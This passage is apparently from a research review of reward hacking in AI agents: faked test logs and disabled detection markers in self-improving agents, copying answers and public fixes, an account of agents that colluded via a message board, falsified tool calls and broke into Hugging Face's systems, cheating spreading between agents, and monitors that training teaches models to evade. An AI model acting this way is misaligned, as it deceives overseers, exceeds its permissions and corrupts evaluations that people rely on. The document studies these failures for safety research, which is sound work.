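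The researchers also added a critique step. The model read the history of its own search, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it found a problem, the warning went into its next prompts. The researchers tested this on the GPU tasks and on ten algorithm problems, where the visible score used only some of the test cases. The table shows the share of runs that improved the visible score without improving the hidden one.

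| When the model reviewed its search | GPU programs | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with the GPU programs, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not, and the reason is unclear. Reviewing each new best score worked best on the GPU programs and worst on the algorithm problems. These results don't support relying on an agent to police its own search. Even with the critique, the search still rewarded whatever raised the visible score.

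### An agent that changed its own log

An agent that can rewrite its harness may also be able to access the grader. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for self-improving agents, warns that such an agent can raise its score by changing the target it is scored against. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks in a workspace where they could interfere with the scoring, and the agents tried to do so in about half the runs.

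The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of coding agents. In each iteration it picks one, usually shows a model the log of a task that the agent failed, and uses the model's proposal to change the agent's code. It then tests the new version. Sakana AI, which developed DGM with a university laboratory, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent sometimes wrote what looked like the log of a successful test run when it had run no tests. This text stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

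The developers asked DGM to solve this problem and gave it a score to optimize. The harness put special markers in the log of every real tool call. A hidden program checked whether the model's own text contained the markers, which would mean the model was imitating a tool call.

In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), one line of agents improved the logging of tool calls and then filtered out the fake ones, scoring 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after two edits, but it had stopped logging the markers used to detect fake tool calls, against explicit instructions. The model could therefore keep inventing tool calls without the check detecting them.

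The developers caught this because DGM also stores every change to an agent's code. The agent had altered the log of its tool calls but not the history of its edits. Hiding the checking program from agents evidently reduced this kind of gaming too, since it was more frequent when they could see the program.

An edit like this can spread even if no agent set out to deceive anyone. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed DGM's public logs. DGM randomly picks the failed task that prompts each edit, so the paper could test whether an edit was more likely to fix that task than the agent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the task that prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The paper also simulated edits whose average effect was zero, and kept the better agents by DGM's rules. The best simulated agent typically solved 51% of its tasks,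 close to the 50% that DGM reached.

The failure logs may still have been useful, because DGM's edits are meant to be general improvements, and He's test would not detect an edit that helps with every task equally. But if most of the gains come from selection, it will keep an edit that inflates the score as readily as one that improves the agent.

### Classifying harmful edits

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the released records of five systems for edits that undermine the improvement process. They label each one with a role and an obligation. The role is the job of the affected code:

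- execution runs a version of the agent
- evaluation turns its results into scores
- selection decides which versions to keep
- recording stores versions, results and decisions
- propagation passes versions, memory or records to later iterations

The obligation is the condition that the edit violates.

| Obligation | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
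| Representational fidelity | A record matches the value or event it stands for |
| Procedural integrity | An edit follows the rules for a computation or decision |
| Authorization and access boundaries | The code uses only what it has permission to use |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and data keep their proper contents |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item is linked to the version and run it came from |
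| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present |

Suppose the harness of the date-parser agent correctly computes a score of 11 out of 12, and the agent adds a line that changes the score to 12 before the harness saves it. The role is recording, because the tests and the grader worked and only the stored result is wrong. The obligation is representational fidelity, because the stored number doesn't match the one the harness computed. Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which two lines, hidden in an otherwise harmless change, overwrite the agent's accuracy with a perfect score.

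Neither label depends on the agent's intentions or on whether the edit raised its score, so a clumsy rewrite of the logging code that loses some results counts as tampering. This is reasonable for judging whether a trace is good evidence, since the results are missing either way. But it means the study's tampering rates don't measure how often agents cheat.

### Testing the auditors

Real harness changes don't have reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write pairs of edits, which they added to recorded changes from three systems. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation. An auditor therefore couldn't recognize tampering by its position or Sol's writing style.

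In one test, the auditor judged lines that the researchers pointed out. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% correct. In a harder test, the auditor received the whole change and had to find the tampering itself.

| Auditor | Tampering edits found | Added harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
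| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. The better auditors could usually find a bad edit but were less reliable at explaining what was wrong with it. Sol identified the right obligation for 61.3% of the tampering edits and the right role for 49.2%. Sol may have had an advantage because it wrote the edits.

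### How far to trust the rates in real runs

Wang and colleagues chose Luna to audit the real runs because it was cheap and fairly accurate. Luna found tampering in all five systems. The last column of the table is calculated from Luna's false positive rate, as explained below.

| System | What it changes | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits needed to produce this rate |
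|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs written as code | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the process that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| DGM | Coding agents | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces, but not its own harness | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | Workflows of model calls | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

Luna's false positive rate of 6.3% applies to a single harmless edit, while the rates in the table apply to whole iterations, which can contain many edits. If an iteration contains m harmless edits and Luna judges each independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

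1 − (1 − 0.063)^m

For ten edits this is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%, so Luna would report tampering in nearly half of clean iterations with ten edits. The last column gives the number of harmless edits at which false alarms alone would produce the observed rate, which is three for AFlow. Wang and colleagues note that real changes often contain many edits across several files, so even the larger numbers in that column aren't unrealistic.

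Random false alarms don't explain the ADAS results well, though. If errors were random, 29 harmless edits per iteration should have produced about 1.8 findings, but Luna reported an average of only 1.12. It found something in most iterations, but seldom much more than one thing. This suggests that Luna was reacting to a recurring feature of ADAS's changes, unless it combined several suspicious edits into one finding. It may have judged this feature correctly each time or repeated the same mistake.

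Real edits may also produce a different false positive rate. The harmless edits in the test were deliberately close to tampering, and most ordinary edits are probably easier to recognize as harmless. But Sol wrote each test edit to be clearly harmless, while real code contains many doubtful cases, such as a logging change that drops a field that may not be needed. The 6.3% also excludes any false alarms about the original edits around the added ones, because the original edits had no labels. Luna's errors may not be independent either, since a model that misreads one logging change is likely to misread similar ones.

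The rates could also be too low, because Luna missed a quarter of the tampering in the test. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of its findings by hand, but the rates in the table include every finding, including those nobody checked. Until somebody labels a random sample of iterations from each system by hand, the figures are more useful for choosing which runs to examine than for estimating how often agents tamper.

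### Edits that later versions inherit

The type of finding varied between systems. In DGM, 30% of the 166 findings, or about 50, concerned recording. Some may be harmless, since coding agents have good reasons to edit logging code. But if even a few are real tampering, parts of the logs that guide DGM's later edits are unreliable. The audit covered DGM's main runs, so it presumably doesn't include the agent that removed the markers, which came from a separate experiment.

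In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. An auditor that looked only for altered logs would have missed most of them.

In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The final best agents contained an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, compared with 0.3 in AFlow, whose runs were much shorter.

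This shows that an early fault can affect the scores or logs of many later versions, so reviewing only the latest change isn't enough. It doesn't show that tampering helped those agents win, since a new version inherits all unchanged code, whether it's useful, harmful or irrelevant. Luna's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it misread one harmless early edit, every descendant that still contains that edit gets a false finding.

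## Agents that find stored answers or share knowledge of a scorer

A shortcut can pass from one run to another even if the agent's code doesn't change. An agent that can read the records of earlier runs, or of other agents at work, may find the expected answer, a trick that already worked, or notes on how the scorer operates.

### Old results in the working folder

Wahi saw agents find stored answers in early tests of contract review. The agents could read files, and their working folders still held results from previous evaluations. In one run, the agent reasoned about the task for eleven steps, found it ambiguous, and then searched its folder instead of rereading the text. It opened the old results, found the expected answer for its case and copied it. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string."

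When the agents could access the old files, they passed all 47 cases in one test suite. Without file tools, and with the old results deleted, they passed 32 (68.1%). On five other suites, they also scored 100% with access to the files, and between 35.3% and 88.9% without it.

A mistake in the answer key for the 47-case suite exposed the copying. In one case, the key treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, yet the agents had passed the case. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, as canaries. A perfect score alone might not have raised suspicion, because in the smallest suite the clean score was already eight out of nine and copying added only one case.

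The clean scores may be somewhat too low because the agents also lost access to legitimate reference files. In one suite, four cases timed out because the agent had no tool to open a file that it was prompted to read.

### Fixes from the internet

Coding benchmarks built from past bugs have a similar weakness, since the real fixes are usually public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a 2026 audit by the coding-tool company Cursor. Cursor used a model to review the traces of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without showing it which attempts had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's git history in 9%.

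Cursor then ran the tests again with the git history removed and internet access blocked, except for downloading software packages.

| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
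| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro were copies, the copies contributed about 55 of its 87 points. But sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had copied without the published fix. This estimate is rough because Jain gives no error rate for the model that read the traces.

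The effect on comparisons between models is larger. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by only 6.0 points without it, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. Sealing also cuts agents off from ordinary documentation, but this probably explains little of the drop, since Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark.

The size of the gap depends on the setup. Agents tried to find the fix more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping. Cursor also used older copies of the test environments, and SWE-bench has since removed later git history from its environments.

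Cursor sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Anthropic's models, and recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench, so it has an interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable. However, the audit's results were unfavorable to Composer, which lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study, and fell further behind Opus 4.8.

Looking up a published fix is often the right thing to do at work, and Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow it. Evaluators can report both the open score, which reasonably measures how well an agent handles problems that somebody has already solved, and the sealed score, which is a better guide to how it would repair a new bug.

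Some of the behaviour would be improper in either setting. One agent obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message they expected.

As in Wahi's case, an obstacle in the task could start the search. One agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the test environment had a later version in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and became more inclined to look for the fix.

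### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to learn how a benchmark would score them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report.

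The ExploitGym benchmark gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the flaw doesn't make this possible, so the task has no honest solution.

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on such tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents installed software from a shared internal server, and some that were stuck discovered they could leave messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 90% of the runs that used the main message board came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

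The impossible tasks were an important cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on this message board were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, which they could have submitted for full marks. However, some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to confirm that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't do this, but the agents shared their mistaken belief along with their discoveries. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into finding ways to defeat the check they expected.

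An isolated agent can't learn from the scoring of its submission, because its run ends when it submits. The message board removed this limit. Agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that could ruin their own result, so that the others would learn more about the scoring. One of them reported the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Together, the agents acted as an optimizer, though OpenAI hadn't given any of them access to another agent's results.

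The attack grew out of this research. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. They found login credentials that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and on 11 July they got into the company's production systems. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely.

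Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

### What the transcripts could establish

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain falsified tool calls. The falsified calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. For example, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the result "SPOOFTEST".

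The agents interfered with the tool calls, so the log accurately recorded a false result. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents never changed a transcript after OpenAI's systems had stored it. The tests were easy to recognize despite the false results, partly because the agents had discussed them openly in their visible reasoning, which they apparently didn't expect the scorer to read.

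The transcripts and the message board together answered some questions much better than others.

| Question | What the records showed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the messages? | The exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages, and the likely author of six more | Messages that agents exchanged through other channels |
| When did things happen? | Approximate times, based on moments when an agent saw a clock | The exact order of events that were close together |
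| Did agents alter their transcripts? | At least 96 transcripts with small, obvious tests | Subtler changes, and anything after 13 July |
| How would the agents have cheated in the end? | Their plans and experiments | What many would have submitted, because a large group stopped at once early on 12 July for unknown reasons |

The answers also depended on which transcripts OpenAI provided. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. When messages about the attack were later sampled, only about a quarter were traced to agents in this set. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run in the period that had used the main board and added about 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified tool calls, which an earlier search for deception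 had missed.

The message board filled some gaps in the transcripts. When an agent's machine reset, the agent's most recent steps disappeared from both the transcript and its memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent remarked in its reasoning on messages it had written but didn't remember. Agents could have altered the board, however, because they had administrator access to the server by 13 July and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in a way that matters, but they can't rule it out.

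Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators estimate they used about $400,000 of model calls, far more than it costs to read the traces of an ordinary evaluation. Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

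Nobody reviewed these transcripts while the agents were running, so even a perfect reviewer would have been too late to stop the attack. But there had been warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use an earlier message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI didn't notice the July activity until the 19th, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

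OpenAI had monitors that read visible reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may overestimate what the monitors could have done in July, since OpenAI has used lessons from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognizing such behaviour.

### Copying a cheat that the system accepted

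One agent justified continuing the attack by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". The incident can't show how much the peers' behavior mattered, because most of these agents were already stuck and looking for a way to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated the effects of the two reasons in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

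Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with labels showing whether the system had accepted each submission.

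Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

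In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems may be easier to cheat on. A team with such a problem would have more cheats in its record, and its agents would also be more likely to cheat without seeing one. Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by setting the number of accepted cheats in each record.

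| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large but not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An accepted cheat gives the next agent both a working method and a sign that the system allows it. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore made copying more likely, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated.

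Warnings from an honest teammate worked best before the system had approved anything. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on the next task, at least within the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The effect was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes; the figures were then 39% and 32%.

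Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it grew to 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so whether a cheat spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

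Every task in these experiments had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results therefore don't show how often cheating would start or spread among agents whose tasks have honest solutions. Vaid also leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it.

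## Training agents on what reviewers find

Many of the agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat after seeing that the system had accepted it. Training can have a similar effect on the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a model so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely, so if gaming earns full marks, training reinforces it. An obvious remedy is to have a reviewer read the trace of each training run and subtract points when it flags gaming:

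R = s − λF

Here R is the reward, s is the task score, F is 1 if the reviewer flags the run and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. An agent can raise R by behaving better or by being flagged less often for the same behaviour, and the formula gives no extra reward for the first.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose gaming scores 1 and honest work scores 0.6 on average. If the reviewer has recall r and false positive rate f, gaming earns 1 − λr on average and honest work earns 0.6 − λf. Honest work pays better only if

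λ(r − f) > 0.4

At a false positive rate of 0.05, GPT-5.4's recall on the full *Terminal Wrench* traces is 0.82, so λ has to exceed 0.4 / 0.77, or 0.52. Its recall on actions and results alone is 0.44, which raises the threshold for λ to 0.4 / 0.39, or 1.03.

With λ set at 1, gaming therefore earns less than honest work at first, 0.18 compared with 0.55. But recall depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the reviewer, and training changes that behaviour. If recall falls to 0.44, gaming earns 0.56, while honest work still earns 0.55. A larger penalty can make up for lower recall only while recall exceeds the false positive rate. Below that rate, the penalty falls more heavily on honest runs than on gamed ones.

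OpenAI gave an early warning about this in a March 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the study found that models could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving if training directly penalized "bad thoughts". OpenAI put no direct pressure on the visible reasoning of the two models on that card.

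### Three training environments with loopholes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda compared ways of using a reviewer during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on three kinds of task, each with a loophole.

| Task | Reward | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a programming problem | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the test function |
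| Answer a patient's question | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion | Telling patients what they want to hear |
| Write a short biography | Points for detail, correctness and quality, with detail counted double | Inventing facts |

One type of reviewer was a judge, a larger language model that read Qwen3-4B's answer. The other was a probe, a small classifier that read Qwen3-4B's internal activations. Qwen3-4B wrote no visible reasoning, so the experiments tested penalties on answers and activations but not on reasoning.

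The simplest intervention on the programming task subtracted 3 points for each answer the reviewer flagged. With each type of reviewer, most of the ten training runs still ended in gaming.

The same inequality helps explain why. Wong and colleagues estimate that the model could solve about 35% of the problems when gaming began to rise sharply. Before penalties, an honest attempt then earned about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average, compared with 3.5 for gaming, so λ(r − f) had to exceed 1.95 for honest attempts to score higher. The last column of the table applies this condition to the error rates they measured on separate examples. The table also includes two artificial reviewers, which they made by flipping correct labels at random.

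| Reviewer | Recall | False positive rate | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 0.67 | 0.035 | 3.1 |
| Probe | 0.51 | 0.096 | 4.7 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4.9 |

A 3-point penalty was large enough only for the first of these. It was far too small for the probe and slightly too small for the judge, even before the model had adapted to either. The judge's accuracy then dropped by 43% in the three runs where Wong and colleagues tracked it.

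The reviewer with 70% accuracy needed the largest penalty, yet it suppressed gaming at least as well as the judge and the probe. Its errors were random, so the model couldn't learn a pattern from them. Wong and colleagues conclude that a reviewer's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work during training. In their comparison of judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were also about equally accurate before training (85.2% and 85.7%), but the model trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B.

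### Which interventions reduced gaming

Wong and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty, the threshold for a flag, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or grew with the reviewer's suspicion. Light or infrequent penalties had no effect. Runs ended in gaming less often as the reviewer's share of the reward increased, but strong pressure also made the probe less reliable. Under the heaviest of the penalties that grew with suspicion, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model giving only wrong answers.

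Screening, a milder option, drops flagged answers from training without penalizing them. It kept the probe's readings of the model stable, but some runs still learned to game, and it didn't help when used with the judge. Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. Under those labels, an answer was gaming only if it replaced the tests and didn't solve the problem. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data, so the model kept learning to replace tests, and no penalty discouraged it.

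Easier problems reduced gaming even without a reviewer. All the unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in gaming, compared with 60% on the easiest set, where it also began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set changed little, so the easier problems apparently did more than postpone the gaming. This fits the training method, which compares 16 answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If most of the 16 are honest and correct, a gamed answer with the same reward is barely above average and gets little reinforcement.

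For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues combined a lower threshold and easier questions with either a stronger judge or probe screening.

| Task | Reviewer | Change in the gaming rate compared with no reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient questions | Probe | −22.4 points |
| Patient questions | Judge | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | −86.2 points |

A reviewer that produces many false positives can still be useful in training. Lowering the threshold of the probe for patient questions raised its recall from 18% to 75% and its false positive rate from 10% to 48%. At that rate, the probe would be nearly useless to a person checking flags from a finished evaluation. When the probe screens answers for training, a false positive only discards a good answer, and the model can write more.

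The medical results also show why a weak model can learn to exploit a loophole even when honest work can score higher. Half the patients' suggestions were right, so a model that always agreed would average 0.75 points without any medical knowledge. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of the standard training questions correctly.

These results are for one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. The researchers also set the judges' thresholds using labelled examples from the same tasks, which a developer facing an unknown loophole wouldn't have.

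### The case for leaving visible reasoning out

Some researchers want to keep visible reasoning out of training altogether, so that it can serve as an independent check afterwards. MacDermott uses a numerical example to argue for this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's ideas for training produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others.

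If the developer trains a model with each idea and discards the models that fail the test, 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and 9% are misaligned and pass. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes models during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance that a passing model is aligned to stay near 10%, because a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass.

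The second figure depends on the test being that easy to pass. The first has weaknesses too. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. If the ideas tend to fail together, there may be no aligned model to find. And if 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the rest, a model that passes has just a 2% chance of being aligned.

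Leaving reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that grading only outputs can still make reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports similar damage from rewards that don't match the intended task. A developer who leaves gaming uncorrected to protect the reasoning could therefore end up with both gaming and less informative reasoning.

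Companies have also exposed models' reasoning to the reward function by accident. Anthropic did this with about 8% of the reasoning while training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for visible reasoning). OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models and found no clear decline in its own measure of how well reviewers can monitor them.

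In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood's staff mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. They thought a large effect was unlikely but the tests were too coarse to rule out a narrow one. For example, if a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs and the grader marked those runs down, the model could stop mentioning it without changing OpenAI's measure. They tentatively estimated a 3% chance that training suppressed something of this kind.

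### The case for using reviewers' findings

In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026), Nanda replies that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, so developers should find out by experiment which ones are safe to use. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on more of these stand-ins and points out that current models already learned much of their good behaviour this way.

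Leaving gaming uncorrected also has risks, though the evidence is mixed on how much it leads to other bad behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested models that had learned to cheat under a weak grader. The models scored 0% on the paper's main test of misalignment but showed some other undesirable behaviour.

The essay also cites evidence that training with a good enough lie detector can produce honesty. In experiments by the research organization FAR, models trained with a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies ended up lying more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. This sharp change fits the inequality, since a small increase in recall can make honesty the more rewarded option. Other training changes, such as keeping the model close to an honest starting point, also produced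 honesty.

Much of the disagreement is about what developers can still use to check the result. One commenter on Nanda's post argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still look at the reasoning, but that training on the reasoning removes this check. Nanda answers that one tool may fail while another still works. The experiment by Wong and colleagues suggests that the second tool has to be quite different from the first. Three judges not used in training lost nearly as much accuracy as the one that was, with drops of 30% to 34%.

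The essay quotes a study by Kaufmann and colleagues, which found that rewarding a model's reasoning made it less informative when that reward conflicted with the reward for the output. The two clearly conflict when a developer penalizes thoughts about gaming while the grader still rewards gaming, but asking for readable reasoning does not necessarily create a conflict. On this evidence, a developer who uses flags as penalties should base them on actions and outputs and save the reasoning for checking the result, even though this only partly protects the reasoning.

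There may also be a way to repair damaged reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage with no feedback from a reviewer. It rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict:

reward = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

Here x is the task, z is the reasoning, o is the output that followed, and |o| is its length. The first term measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the second measures how likely it is on average after n pieces of reasoning for the same task. The difference is large when the reasoning contains information specific to that output. Limiting how much the model may change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning discourages it from giving words new private meanings.

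They tried this on a model that gamed 86.3% of its programming tasks and whose reasoning revealed almost none of it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks gamed | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Tasks solved honestly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Recall on gamed runs | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False positive rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Before the extra stage, the reviewer flagged honest runs more often than gamed ones, so no penalty on flagged runs could have made honesty the better strategy. After that stage, a λ above 1.19 would have been enough in the example with scores of 1 and 0.6. But the reviewer still missed more than 60% of the gaming, and turning its flags into a penalty could damage the reasoning again.

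### Repairing the task instead

A developer can also use the reviewer's findings to repair the task or grader, without penalizing the agent. This directly closes the 0.4 gap in the inequality. If a repair lowers the score for gaming from 1 to 0.5, honest work scores higher, at 0.6, without any penalty. For the special-cased date parser, the repair could be a hidden test with another leap day. If the reviewer raises a false alarm, someone spends time inspecting a sound grader, whereas a penalty would count against an honest run.

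The biography task allows a direct comparison because its loophole was the double weight on detail, and Wong and colleagues also trained the model with the normal weight.

| Training | Share of claims that were correct | Detail score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.30 |
| Double weight, no reviewer | 11% | 0.96 |
| Double weight, best judge | 32% | 0.40 |
| Normal weight, no reviewer | 49% | 0.37 |

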